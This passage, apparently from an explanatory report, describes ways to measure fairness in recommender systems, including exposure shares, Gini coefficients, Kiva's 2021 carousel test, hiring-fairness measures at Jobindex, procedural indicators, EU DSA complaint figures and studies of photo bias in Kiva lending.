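The 28% depends on an assumption about how quickly people lose interest as they go down a list. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Copenhagen, describes several alternatives that researchers use. Applied to the same five loans, they give very different results:

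| Assumption about attention | Region B's share |
|---|---|
| Every place gets the same attention | 40% |
| Attention falls as 1 ÷ log₂(rank + 1) | 28% |
| 80% of people who look at one loan go on to the next | 27% |
| 50% of people who look at one loan go on to the next | 10% |

An organisation that logs what people look at can estimate the attention weights for its own pages. At Kiva in 2021, a carousel showed four loans and the lender had to click to see more, so attention probably dropped sharply after the fourth. If a redesign put six loans on the screen, staff would need new weights, and they should either recompute the older figures or mark a break in the series.

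A single list is little evidence of how a region is treated over a month. *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (2026) therefore adds up each provider's exposure across all users' lists. If region B held the last two places in half the lists and the first two in the other half, its share of exposure would average 42%, slightly more than its 40% of the places. This calculation expresses the farmers' market idea from Kiva's workshops in numbers.

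Staff also need a comparison value, and researchers disagree about the right one. *Interplay between Upsampling and Regularization for Provider Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2020) uses a group's share of the catalogue, while the 2026 paper defaults to equal exposure for every provider. Suppose region B supplies 40% of the loans on the site, all through one of four lending partners. Its 28% of exposure is too little by the first standard. If the site counted each partner as a provider, 28% would be too much by the second standard, because an equal share would be 25%.

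Another useful idea from the 2020 paper is to measure both the relevance scores that the model predicts for a group and the group's places in the final lists. If region B's loans already score poorly before re-ranking, staff know to look at the scoring model first.

*Personalizing Fairness-aware Re-ranking* (2018) compared simulated recommendations with the catalogue of loans on Kiva, which did not offer recommendations at the time. The simulation used eight months of transactions by 178,788 lenders. One standard algorithm recommended loans from Oceania about a tenth as often as their share of the catalogue would suggest. Because each loan leaves the site once it is funded, the study merged loans with the same country, purpose, sector, borrower gender and approximate size. The result therefore describes types of loan, and individual borrowers within a type may have fared differently.

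### When exposure and funding disagree

Region B's loans can get less exposure than region A's and still reach their full amount as often. In the five-loan example, the average exposure is 0.71 for a loan from A and 0.41 for a loan from B, or 58% as much. Suppose that A's loans are for $1,000 and B's are for $575. At $25 per contribution, A's loans need 40 contributions and B's need 23, also 58% as many. If contributions arrive in proportion to exposure, loans from both regions fill at the same speed, and the same share of them reach their full amount in time.

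The exposure indicator shows a large disadvantage for B, while the funding rate shows none. Both indicators are reasonable, and which one matters depends on what the organisation promised. It has broken its promise if it promised borrowers an equal chance to be seen, but not if it promised them equal access to money. In the second case, giving B's loans the same exposure as A's would make them fill in little more than half the time they take now.

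Tracking both numbers also helps staff find the source of a problem. If B's loans had equal exposure and still failed more often, changing the ranking would not address the cause, which might be lenders' preferences, the size of the loans or the way the partner writes its listings.

### Inequality across all providers

Comparisons between groups can hide large differences within them. An inequality score avoids this by looking at every provider separately. The best known is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. With n providers in order from the least exposure to the most, where eⱼ is the exposure of the provider in position j, the formula is:

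Gini = Σ (2j − n − 1) × eⱼ ÷ (n × Σ eⱼ)

The Gini coefficient is 0 when every provider has the same exposure and approaches 1 when one provider out of many has all of it. Four loans that appear 10, 20, 30 and 40 times have a Gini coefficient of (−30 − 20 + 30 + 120) ÷ (4 × 100) = 0.25.

*Beyond Personalization* (2019) tracked this score for 368 days on the social media site Steemit, based on the number of times each creator's content appeared in recommendations, to compare how strongly different algorithms concentrated attention on a few creators.

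A fairness score can depend heavily on the length of the time window. If a site promotes one of four loans each day in rotation, the daily Gini is always 0.75, the highest possible score for four loans, but the Gini over four days is 0 because every loan has had its turn. For a loan with thirty days to raise money, a weekly or monthly figure is probably more informative than a daily one. The Gini also stays the same when two borrowers swap places, so a steady score could mean that the same borrowers lose every month or that different ones do. Staff should therefore also look at who is at the top and bottom.

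The same formula works for users if staff replace exposure with the quality of each person's recommendations. Rampisela gives an example with two groups, of 11 and 901 users, whose average scores for recommendation quality were 0.546 and 0.471 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Gini was only 0.037 between the groups but 0.446 across the 912 individuals, because quality varied widely within the groups. The example was hand-picked, but experiments with eight recommenders and three datasets showed the same general pattern.

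Outcome indicators for users can also cover who receives an item at all, as Meta's variance measure for housing advertisements does.

### Kiva's live test of 2021

In 2021 Kiva tried to change one of these outcomes, the time loans take to fund. In their paper on the test, Burke and colleagues report that most loans were fully funded within four days of listing. After that, interest fell to a low plateau and rose slightly just before the thirty-day deadline. Kiva promoted new loans and expiring ones, so a loan that didn't fund in the first few days could wait for weeks. The stated goal was to equalise funding times across loans. According to internal estimates, promoting the loans least likely to fund could also lead to about 2,000 more funded loans a year.

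Kiva's answer was the "Spotlighted by Kiva" carousel, which it filled in three steps:

1. Thirty models, one for each day of the listing period, predicted which loans would fail to reach their full amount that day. They used 74 features of the loan and its traffic, such as how often people had viewed it.
2. The system drew a pool of 100 loans at random, giving those with a higher predicted risk of failure a better chance of selection.
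3. The website displayed the 20 loans in the pool with the highest risk.

For 20 days, some visitors saw this carousel in second place on the page. Others saw the "Groups" carousel there, which contained loans to groups of borrowers and was normally the second most successful on the site. Kiva compared the add-to-basket rate, or how often people who encountered a carousel put one of its loans in their basket. The rate for the new carousel was 126% higher among anonymous visitors and 38% higher among logged-in lenders. The other nine carousels showed no statistically significant change, and Kiva kept the new one permanently.

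This is good evidence that a carousel of struggling loans did not put lenders off. Much of the earlier research had assumed that fairer recommendations would be less appealing, usually based on old data rather than live tests. Kiva also kept the contents of its other carousels the same, so uninterested lenders could easily ignore the change.

But the goal was equal funding time, and the paper reports no funding times or funding rates. The researchers chose the add-to-basket rate because people fund loans for many reasons, which makes it hard to isolate the recommender's effect. That is a sensible reason to measure baskets as well, but a loan in a basket has received no money. The largest increase was among anonymous visitors, many of whom, according to the paper, were only exploring the site and may not have intended to lend.

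The comparison with "Groups" also makes the percentages hard to interpret. Group loans are often larger, and some lenders may prefer to help an individual. If so, part of the increase would have appeared with any carousel of individual borrowers. Groups also lost a prominent place for the visitors in the test, and the paper does not report what happened to group loans.

The test could not easily have measured funding time because it split site visits, not loans, between the two conditions. Visitors in both conditions could contribute to the same loan, so its funding time didn't reflect either condition alone. To measure the effect on borrowers, Kiva could have kept a random half of the loans that qualified for the carousel out of it, then compared how many in each half were fully funded by day 10 and day 30. Even this comparison would probably exaggerate the benefit, since some of the money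 for the promoted loans might otherwise have gone to the loans Kiva held back.

### Defects in published measures

An organisation can also measure the right outcome with a faulty formula. Rampisela examined more than 29 fairness measures for recommenders, analysing them mathematically and computing them on real and artificial data. All the measures of exposure across individual items had at least one theoretical defect.

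The most common defect is that a score cannot reach the ends of its scale. Suppose a site has 100 loans and shows ten each to five lenders. There are only 50 places, so at least half the loans go unseen. The lowest possible Gini is therefore 0.50, which looks mediocre even though it is the best score the site could get. The highest is 0.90, when all five lenders see the same ten loans.

This matters even more over time. If ten lenders visit the following month, there are 100 places and every loan can appear once, so the best possible Gini is now 0. Suppose the actual score is 0.50 in both months. A chart would show a flat line, although the site has gone from the best possible result to one more than halfway towards the worst. Rampisela's remedy is to rescale each score between the best and worst results that are achievable:

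rescaled score = (score − best) ÷ (worst − best)

This gives 0 for the first month and 0.56 for the second.

Other defects are specific to one measure:

- **Fraction of satisfied items** counts the items that receive at least their equal share of places, rounded down. With 50 places and 100 loans, the equal share is half a place, which rounds down to zero. Every loan is therefore "satisfied", and the site gets a perfect score even if the same ten loans fill every list. Rampisela found no way to fix this without changing the idea behind the measure.
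- **Entropy** measures how evenly recommendations are spread, but the original formula requires the logarithm of zero if any item never appears. On data from the music site Last.fm, it could not produce a score for any of the seven recommenders in the test. The remedy is to add up only the items that do appear, and then rescale.
- **Qualification fairness** is the share of items that appear at least once, however often they appear. Suppose a catalogue has five songs and three listeners see two each. If three songs appear twice each, the score is 0.6. If those songs appear three times, twice and once, the score is still 0.6. An older measure, Jain's index, falls from 0.6 to 0.51, so Rampisela suggests using that one when frequency matters.

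Even measures that work as intended can give conflicting scores for the same result. In an artificial test, one item appeared in everyone's list of ten and different items filled the other nine places. Qualification fairness and two other measures gave scores of about 0.9, close to perfect, while Jain's index was close to 0. A manager who saw only one of these scores could not tell how strict the measure was.

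Rampisela recommends using the original formulas only to compare systems, and the corrected ones to judge how close a system is to the fairest possible result. Many of the measures rank systems in nearly the same order, so reporting all of them adds little. It is more useful to report fairness for both individuals and groups, and to report it separately from recommendation quality, because several measures that combine fairness and quality barely respond to changes in either.

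Separate scores can also show that fairness reduces quality less than expected. On the Last.fm data, the recommender with the most even exposure had a quality score of 0.219 and a Gini of 0.78, compared with 0.223 and 0.88 for the one with the highest quality.

The thesis mostly evaluates recommendations at a single point in time and leaves the detailed study of fairness over many rounds to future work, which is an important limit for anyone building an indicator.

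### Matching measures to needs in hiring

A sound formula can still measure the wrong kind of fairness for a service. In *A Survey of Research on Fair Recommender Systems*, Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 130 papers and found that many do not address what would be fair in a particular service.

In *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, Kaya and Bogers (2025) started with that question at Jobindex, which runs Denmark's largest job portal. Its recommender compares a job advertisement with more than 160,000 CVs and suggests candidates to Jobindex's recruiters, who contact the ones they like. The recruiters are the users and the job seekers are the providers. The companies with vacancies never see the recommendations, but they depend on the result.

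The researchers interviewed 10 recruiters, 16 other employees, 9 job seekers and 5 companies. When asked what fairness meant, most people talked about individuals, saying that anyone with the right qualifications should have the same chance, whatever their age, gender or origin. When later asked how a recruiter could check a list of 20 recommended candidates, people started to talk about groups, which is understandable because it is hard to tell from a single candidate whether a list is biased. The way an organisation asks about fairness can therefore affect which indicator it ends up with.

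Kaya and Bogers then matched what people had asked for to existing measures:

| What people wanted | Measure | Whose outcome it describes |
|---|---|---|
| A list that reflects the pool of qualified people | Conditional demographic disparity, which compares selection rates between groups among qualified candidates | Groups of job seekers |
| No group stuck at the bottom of the list | Skew, which compares a group's share of the ranked list with the desired share | Groups of job seekers |
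| A mix of ages, genders and origins | Diversity across categories | Groups of job seekers |
| As many job seekers as possible reached | Coverage (the share of job seekers who are ever recommended) or the Gini coefficient | Individual job seekers |
| The same service for small and large companies | Difference in the average number of candidates contacted for each | Companies |

The first measure fits what most participants said. One participant imagined 25 qualified candidates for a job, five of them women, and thought it normal for one in five of the people contacted to be a woman. That result would count as bias against women under a measure based on equal numbers. Only one participant fully supported equal quotas.

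However, the measure does not account for the order of the list. Suppose the recommender picks ten of those 25 candidates, including two women, and ranks the women ninth and tenth. They have 20% of the places, the same as their share of the pool, but only 13% of the exposure under the logarithmic formula. One recruiter admitted getting distracted at around the twentieth CV, so on a longer list the order could determine who gets a call.

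The weak point of a comparison among qualified people is the definition of "qualified". If the definition excludes people unfairly, the comparison will not detect it. Kaya and Bogers warn that women may have different work experience from men because of past discrimination. Some employees also wanted to count personality or cultural fit as a qualification, which would make the comparison even less reliable. Staff could check for unfair exclusion by also reporting the share of each group that the definition leaves out.

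The measures are still proposals, because the researchers had not yet computed any of them on Jobindex's real recommendations. They also interviewed only a small and not very diverse group of job seekers and companies. They plan to use the measures in regular audits of both the software and the recruiters' choices. If women made up 20% of the qualified pool and 20% of the recommended candidates, but only 10% of the people whom recruiters contacted, Jobindex would know that the drop came after the recommender produced its list.

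## How can the fairness of a procedure be measured?

Jobindex could see from outcome figures that women dropped out after the recommender had produced its list, but not whether recruiters applied the same rules to every candidate or whether someone could get a mistake in a CV corrected. To measure those things, staff need records of how the organisation makes its decisions, such as change logs, appeals files and meeting minutes.

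Leventhal's six rules are a good guide to what to look for in these records, and we add users' control as a seventh. Platforms already publish figures on complaints, but most of the other indicators below are suggestions for how an organisation could measure how well it follows a rule.

### Consistency and freedom from bias

The simplest test of consistency is to compare items that should get the same treatment. Kiva could pair loans that have the same country, purpose, amount, lending partner and listing date, then report the share of pairs in which one loan got more than twice the exposure of the other. Comparing group averages could hide such differences.

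Some differences within pairs are intentional. Kiva's carousel for struggling loans drew its pool partly at random, so one of two identical loans could be left out. The procedure is still consistent if both had the same chance of being picked. Manual exceptions are more worrying, and staff can measure them directly, for example as the share of promoted loans that an employee added by hand.

Pairs can also reveal bias. Suppose Kiva finds 1,000 pairs of loans that differ only in the borrower's gender. If gender makes no difference, the woman's loan should get more exposure in about 500 pairs, and the count will usually fall between 470 and 530. A count of 600 is unlikely to be due to chance, so staff would need to explain it.

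Another check uses feature attribution methods, which estimate how much each input, such as the country or the loan amount, contributed to a score. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) surveys procedural fairness metrics based on these estimates. If the photo contributed far more to women's scores than to men's, the model would be scoring the two groups by different criteria, even if their average scores were equal.

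Bias can also come from the people who set the ranking weights. A change log lets staff compute the share of ranking changes with a reason recorded before launch. If Larkfield, the invented music service, made 40 changes in a quarter and recorded a reason in advance for 34, the share would be 85%. But staff can easily raise this percentage by entering vague reasons such as "to improve engagement". It would be more useful to know how many of the 40 changes moved Larkfield's own recordings up the list, and whether the people who approved them had anything to gain.

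### Accuracy and correction

A recommender can treat everyone alike and still work from wrong information. To measure accuracy, staff can have people check the facts the system relies on, such as a song's language and genre, for a random sample of items. They should report the error rate for each group, because a low overall rate can hide a high rate in a small group. If 5% of Larkfield's songs are in Welsh, error rates of 20% for Welsh songs and 1% for the rest would give an overall rate of about 2%.

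For correction, the obvious indicators are the share of complaints that reviewers uphold and the median time they take to decide. The time is fairly easy to interpret, but the share upheld is not. A rate of 40% could mean the original decisions were poor or the reviewers were open-minded, while a rate of 2% could mean the original decisions were excellent or the reviewers approved nearly all of those decisions without looking.

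The fairness of an appeal also depends on who reviews it. Robert and colleagues consider it fairer for dismissed workers to appeal to a third party than to the supervisor who dismissed them. A platform can therefore report the share of appeals decided by someone outside the team that made the original decision.

None of these figures include people who never complain, such as the singer who doesn't know that Larkfield's spam filter has removed her track. Larkfield can include them by checking a sample of the removals that nobody appealed. A full specification might look like this:

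| Part | Larkfield's entry |
|---|---|
| Concept | Artists' ability to get a wrong removal corrected |
| Population | Songs that the spam filter removed in a given month |
| Numerator and denominator | Wrongly removed songs that Larkfield restored in time, divided by all wrongly removed songs |
| Time window | Seven days from each removal |
| Data source | The appeals file, plus a human check of 500 randomly chosen removals that nobody appealed |
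| Comparison value | The same share in earlier months, and separate shares for artists with and without a record company |
| Owner | A named analyst outside the team that runs the filter |
| Decision | Whether to notify artists of removals, hire more reviewers or loosen the filter |

Suppose the filter removes 10,000 songs in March. Artists appeal 600 of the removals, and Larkfield upholds 40% of the appeals, restoring 240 songs, 180 of them within seven days. The checkers then find 25 mistakes in their sample of 500, which suggests about 470 mistakes among the 9,400 removals that nobody appealed. Larkfield therefore wrongly removed about 710 songs and restored 180 of them, or about 25%, in time.

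With a sample this small, the true figure could easily be from 19% to 33%, so staff should ignore a change of a few points from one month to the next. The calculation also assumes that reviewers were right to reject the other 360 appeals, so a second reviewer should recheck some of them.

Even a quick correction may leave the artist worse off, because a song that returns after six days has missed most of its first week. Robert and colleagues use the term restorative justice for making up for what the injured person lost, and found little coverage of it in the papers they reviewed. Larkfield could measure restorative justice as the share of restored songs that later received the exposure they had missed.

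### Representation and ethical standards

Server logs contain almost nothing about representation, so the evidence has to come from documents. Staff can count how many ranking changes they consulted the affected providers about before launch. They should also count how many of the providers' proposals they adopted or answered with a reason. Otherwise, an organisation could improve its score by holding meetings and ignoring what providers said.

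Who attends also matters. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues warn that feedback from participants can worsen inequities if it overrepresents the most vocal or most available people. If 80% of Larkfield's artists have no record company but only 10 of the 40 artists on its advisory panel (25%) lack one, the panel underrepresents artists without a record company, however often it meets.

The rule on ethical standards is the hardest of the six to measure from records, because it refers to what the people concerned believe. Larkfield could check whether each kind of data the ranking uses has a written purpose, an approval and a notice to listeners. Some of this data may be sensitive. The hours at which someone plays music, for example, may reveal a night job or insomnia. Complete records would show that staff had thought about using such data, but staff can find out whether listeners are comfortable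 with its use only by asking them.

### Users' control

A control is useful only if people can find it and it has an effect. Staff can therefore report the share of users who open the control, the share who change a setting, and the share whose recommendations differ as a result. Measuring the last share requires running the recommender twice for a sample of users, once with the new setting and once with the old one.

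Kiva's proposed indicator, the percentage of lenders who search versus those who rely on recommendations, is also about control. One possible specification is:

| Part | Possible entry for Kiva |
|---|---|
| Concept | Lenders' control over which loans they consider |
| Population | Everyone who chose at least one loan on the website or through an email in a given month |
| Numerator and denominator | Lenders who chose more than half of their loans after typing a search term or setting a filter, divided by the whole population |
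| Time window | One calendar month |
| Data source | The log of searches, filters and clicks, matched to completed loans |
| Comparison value | The same month a year earlier, separately for first-time and returning lenders |
| Owner | A named analyst in the team responsible for lenders' experience |
| Decision | Whether to make filters or recommendations more prominent, or to ask new lenders which they prefer |

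Under this rule, a lender who filters for Kenya counts as searching even though an algorithm orders the results, because the lender has narrowed the choice. The population excludes people who lend automatically, so Kiva should report their number separately. Kiva's filters change with current events, and a popular new filter could raise the percentage even if nothing else changed.

Suppose the population is 10,000 lenders in both years and the share who search rises from 40% to 48%. Lenders may be making more of their own choices, or they may have stopped liking what Kiva recommends. A second measure can help distinguish these explanations by counting the lenders who searched only after scrolling past recommended loans and choosing none.

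Suppose 1,000 of last year's 4,000 searchers saw Kiva's suggestions, didn't want them, and then searched. If 1,050 of this year's 4,800 searchers did the same, then 750 of the 800 extra searchers went straight to the search page, which looks like autonomy. If 1,800 did, the whole increase comes from people who saw Kiva's suggestions and didn't want them.

The second measure is imperfect because a lender who goes straight to search may have given up on recommendations months ago. First-time lenders have no such history, so a similar rise among them would make disappointment a less likely explanation. The most dissatisfied people may leave without lending, and neither measure includes them, so Kiva should also track the share of visits that end without a loan.

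### Experiments on transparency and control

Do people actually think a procedure is fairer when they understand it and can change the result? Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, tested this with 71 people in 23 groups of two to seven. Each group used Spliddit, a website that divides goods by a mathematical rule, to share out snacks and drinks that cost $1 to $5 each. Participants kept what they received. The experiment had three stages:

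1. Everyone entered their preferences for the items and saw the algorithm's allocation.
2. The researchers explained how the algorithm worked and showed a table of everyone's preferences and what each person got.
3. Each person could try out other allocations, and then the group discussed the result and could change it.

After each stage, participants rated the fairness of the result from 1 to 7. The paper gives average ratings separately for people who were satisfied and less satisfied at the start. Combining them gives these averages for all 71:

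| Stage | Own share | Whole group's result |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation only | 5.38 | 4.79 |
| After the explanation | 5.19 | 5.04 |
| After the chance to change it | 6.00 | 5.92 |

The explanation had mixed effects. Some people had felt sorry for a companion whose snacks looked unappealing, until they saw that the companion had wanted them. Others had been happy with their share but became less happy when they saw how unevenly the algorithm had satisfied the group. By contrast, both kinds of rating rose after the control stage, although only 22% of the groups changed anything. Many participants had looked for a better allocation and failed to find one.

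The share of people who use a control may understate its benefit. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, a usage rate of 22% would have looked disappointing, but the option seems to have helped even people who never used it. Staff should therefore also report how many people know they have a control.

The experiment doesn't prove that control caused the improvement. There was no comparison group, every group went through the stages in the same order, and the last stage combined control with a conversation. Many participants said the conversation itself made the result feel fairer. The stakes were also very low. And a borrower on Kiva can't sit down with the other borrowers and rearrange the list.

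Two of the side effects matter to anyone who plans to publish fairness scores. After seeing the table, 12 participants blamed the people who had entered the preferences rather than the algorithm. One said, "if you feel it's unfair, that's your fault". The numbers also made some groups reluctant to use their own judgement. In one group, a participant wanted to give an item to someone who valued it more, and that person agreed. A third member pointed out that the giver's score would drop, and the group left the allocation unchanged.

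Later experiments tested some elements of a fair procedure separately. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023), 267 people read about a bank that had rejected a fictional customer's online loan application. The researchers randomly varied whether the bank explained the decision, had a human oversee it and let the customer contest it. People saw the procedure as fairer when the customer could contest the decision, but human oversight had no detectable effect.

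However, people still thought Kim had little say. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating for having a voice was −1.84 without a right to contest, and −0.81 or −0.65 with one, depending on the type of appeal. An appeals process is not enough to show that people have a voice, so an organisation should measure the two separately.

Another experiment asked whether people value appeals only because appeals fix mistakes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, had 1,919 American job seekers choose repeatedly between two hypothetical hiring systems. The researchers randomly varied each system's features, including how often it wrongly rejected qualified applicants. Four of the changes had these effects on the chance that people chose a system:

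| Change to the system | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| A human reviews rejections on request | +15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | +12.9 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | +6.8 |

People valued an appeal about as much when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants as when it wrongly rejected 30%. If they wanted appeals only to correct errors, they should have valued them more in the systems that made more errors. An organisation that makes its recommender more accurate therefore still has good reason to track appeals. But the choices were hypothetical, and the descriptions didn't include how long an appeal would take or how likely it was to succeed. People may value a real appeals process much less if it is slow and rarely works.

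### What EU law makes platforms disclose

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires online platforms to make some procedural facts public. Under Article 27, which the compliance firm Prighter reproduces in *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, platforms that use recommender systems must state the main parameters in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must include the most significant criteria and any options users have to influence those parameters. According to the law firm Freshfields, platforms must also explain the relative importance of the parameters, and very large platforms must offer an option that does not rely on profiling.

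If a platform offers such options, it must make them easy for users to reach. But the DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* points out that controls may conflict with a platform's economic interests. These rules also don't require platforms to publish how many people use the controls, so a platform can comply even if hardly anyone uses them.

Staff can build a stricter indicator from the same disclosure. Each month, they could compare the published parameters with the current configuration and count how many days any mismatch has lasted. If engineers halve the weight of recent listening on 1 June and the terms still describe the old ranking on 1 July, the mismatch has lasted 30 days.

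The DSA's rules on complaints have produced more data. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain about a decision and requires platforms to handle complaints in a "timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary manner". In February 2026, the European Commission announced that users had appealed 165 million content moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems since the law took effect, and that platforms had reversed 30% of them.

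Platforms now report on a common template. According to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*, it covers complaints, user notices and response times, broken down by content type, country and month. The first reports, due at the end of February 2026, covered the second half of 2025. It helps to record which version of a report the figures come from, since Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) replaced the original after about a month.

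Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* puts the total in TikTok's report for that period at about 112 million removals. Automated systems handled 93.8% of the violating content without prior human review, and TikTok later confirmed 97.6% of those decisions as accurate. If these percentages apply to the whole total, the automated systems made about 105 million removals, of which about 2.5 million were wrong. The accuracy figure depends on how TikTok looks for mistakes. If TikTok counts every unchallenged removal as correct, the true error rate is higher.

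The blogger Maynard added up the complaints that very large platforms reported for the same six months. The platforms that disclosed outcomes fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of 45.3 million decisions, or 39%. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose their outcomes. Counting those complaints would put the overall rate between 28%, if Google reversed none of the decisions, and 56%, if it reversed them all.

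For a recommender, the main gap in these figures is that they cover only moderation. Pingen (2026) explains in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* that users can challenge reduced visibility as well as removals and suspensions. But a post that ranks low because a model predicts little interest has not broken any rule, so there is no moderation decision to appeal. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms such as TikTok and YouTube, lists disputes about removed or harmful content and suspended accounts in its *Transparency Report* (2026), but none about ordinary ranking. An organisation that wants to know whether providers can challenge their place in a list will have to collect that data itself.

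### When a fair procedure produces an unjust result

A procedure can score well on all these indicators and still be unjust. Suppose Kiva ranked new loans by how quickly earlier loans from the same country had filled. Staff could apply the rule to every loan, record a good reason for it, use accurate data, fix errors within two days and consult every lending partner. Loans from countries that lenders had overlooked would still start at the bottom and fill slowly, so the next loans from those countries would rank low too.

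Appeals would reveal little about whether a rule is just, because reviewers usually check only whether the organisation applied it correctly. A platform that writes an unjust rule and applies it carefully can therefore have an excellent record on appeals. The European Commission reports that 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms and conditions.

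The philosopher John Rawls used the term "pure procedural justice" for cases where there is no independent standard for the right outcome, so a fair procedure is enough to make the result fair. A fair lottery is the usual example. If Kiva drew lots for the first place on a page, the losers would have little to complain about. But most rankings are not lotteries, and Kiva does have an independent standard for a good outcome, since its mission is to get money to people who lack access to finance.

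It is better to read procedural indicators alongside outcomes, as Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues intend. In the Kiva example, funding rates by country would show the harm. The good procedural scores would then point staff to the rule itself as the likely source, since they had applied it properly. If the scores had been poor, staff would have reason to fix their mistakes in applying the rule first, then check whether the gap in funding rates remained.

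Users seem to want information about both the process and its results. In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024), a study of how people report harmful posts, many participants tied the fairness of the process to its results. Some wanted to know what share of flagged posts the platform acted on within a given time.

Using procedural and outcome measures together can expose a harm only if the outcome measures cover the people harmed. If Kiva tracked funding by gender but not by country, staff would not see harm to borrowers in particular countries in either set of numbers, and good procedural scores would make them more confident in a bad rule.

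## How can respectful treatment and people's sense of fairness be measured?

A Kiva borrower may object to how the site portrays her even if her loan is funded on time and staff follow the rules. For example, her listing might describe her as "desperate" and show a photo she never agreed to. Her complaint is about interactional justice, and it would not show up in funding rates or change logs.

Staff can look for evidence in the content the platform shows or ask people how it treated them. Checking content is usually cheaper because the organisation already has it, but only the people concerned know whether they felt respected.

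### Turning photographs into numbers

One of Kiva's proposed indicators is the characteristics of borrowers' photos, such as the emotion they convey. Computing it requires turning the photos into data, which Jenq, Pan and Theseira (2015) did in *Beauty, weight, and skin color in charitable giving* for loans that Kiva listed in June 2009. They hired 41 students in Singapore and Chicago as raters. Each photo received ratings from four students, a man and a woman from each city, who did not know the loan's purpose or size.

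The students rated attractiveness and weight on scales from 1 to 7 and matched skin colour to a chart. They also recorded their impressions of the borrower's character. For example, they judged trustworthiness by guessing whether the borrower would return a lost wallet.

Raters agreed about some of these qualities much more than others. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of consistency, usually falls between 0 and 1, and researchers generally look for at least 0.70. It was 0.96 for weight and 0.87 for skin colour, but only 0.67 for attractiveness and 0.56 for trustworthiness. A standard version of the formula also shows how many raters an organisation would need:

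alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of raters and r is the average correlation between any two raters. With four raters, an alpha of 0.56 means that r is about 0.24. To reach an alpha of 0.70, Kiva would need eight raters for every photo. Whether a borrower looks happy is also a matter of impression, so one employee's opinion would be a poor basis for an indicator.

Raters can also agree with each other and still be wrong. Students in two cities might all read a serious face as unhappy, even if people in the borrower's region rarely smile for photos. Kiva could include raters from that region and report their scores separately.

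Software can rate far more photos than people can. In *Smiles in Profiles*, Athey, Karlan and colleagues (2022) studied 420,765 Kiva loans from 2006 to 2016 using a program that detects more than a hundred features, including smiles and sunglasses. They checked its results against human labels and found that it missed features more often than it detected ones that weren't there. If it misses more smiles in dark or blurry photos, a lending partner with a bad camera could appear to have unhappy borrowers.

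### How appearance affects funding

Jenq and colleagues compared loans with the same size, country, purpose, lending partner and listing date, as far as their statistical model allowed. The table shows how much the time to full funding changed when a photo's rating was one standard deviation higher, which is roughly the difference between an average photo and one rated higher than five-sixths of the others.

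| Raters saw the borrower as | Change in time to full funding |
|---|---|
| More attractive | −11% |
| Heavier | +12% |
| Darker-skinned | +8% |
| More trustworthy | −12% |
| Needier | −6% |

For comparison, asking for 10% more money, or about $70, lengthened the wait by 13%. Lenders therefore treated a more attractive borrower as if she were asking for about $60 less, and a heavier one as if she were asking for $65 more. The result for skin colour is the least certain of the five. Gender made a much bigger difference than any of them. Based on the model, loans to women filled in less than half the time that similar loans to men took.

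Every loan in the sample was fully funded within thirty days, so appearance affected how long borrowers waited but not whether they got the full amount. The typical Kiva loan in those years filled in about ten hours, and 11% of that is about an hour. For a slow loan that took 16 days, 11% is almost two days.

Lenders had no obvious financial reason for these preferences, since none of the ratings predicted which borrowers would default. At the time, however, Kiva's lending partners could repay loans on a borrower's behalf, so the default records may be unreliable. Jenq and colleagues also found less bias among experienced lenders. They suggest that newcomers, faced with a huge number of choices, fall back on unconscious associations.

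These results show which photos were associated with faster funding, but attractive borrowers' listings may also have differed in some way that the model did not include. Athey and colleagues avoided this problem with two experiments, in which 410 and 436 people chose between pairs of borrower profiles. They used AI to produce several versions of each face, for example with and without a smile. In the second experiment, they also lent $10 to a real Kiva borrower whom the participant had picked.

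Their main estimates imply that, all else equal, people would choose a smiling borrower over an unsmiling one about 57% of the time, a borrower in sunglasses over one without them 38% of the time, and a man over a woman 40% of the time. The participants were recent charity donors, not Kiva lenders, but the preference for women also appears in Kiva's data.

Other studies disagree about smiling. Kiva's *What factors affect loan funding times* (2009) concluded that it helps, though Kiva itself called the analysis "fairly rudimentary". *Smiles, Babies, and Status Symbols* (Anderson and Saxton, 2016) found no link between smiling and funding speed among 323 women borrowers. In Jenq and colleagues' data, borrowers who smiled waited 6% less time for funding, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how trustworthy and needy people looked. Lenders may like smiles because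 smiling makes borrowers seem trustworthy.

The findings on children conflict too. Anderson and Saxton found that loans filled faster when the photo included a baby, while Jenq and colleagues found that loans with children in the photo took 12% longer to fill. Kiva's site and its lenders have changed a lot since these loans appeared, so staff should check recent data before acting on any of the results.

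### Why a funding gap is weak evidence of disrespect

If lenders fund slim borrowers faster than heavy ones, the gap shows that lenders prefer slim people and that heavy people wait longer as a result. But it is weak evidence of how Kiva itself treated either group, because lenders would still have their preferences even if the platform presented every borrower with dignity.

A site can also treat everyone badly without creating a gap between groups. If every listing called the borrower "desperate", loans might fill at the same speed for all groups, but every borrower would have the same reason to feel insulted.

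Closing the gap also doesn't necessarily make the treatment more respectful. According to MicroCapital's *Study*, a news brief on research into lenders' bias, Kiva was reportedly considering making photos less prominent, or redesigning profiles so that lenders would spend more time reading. Either change might reduce bias, but a shopkeeper proud of her shop may want lenders to see it.

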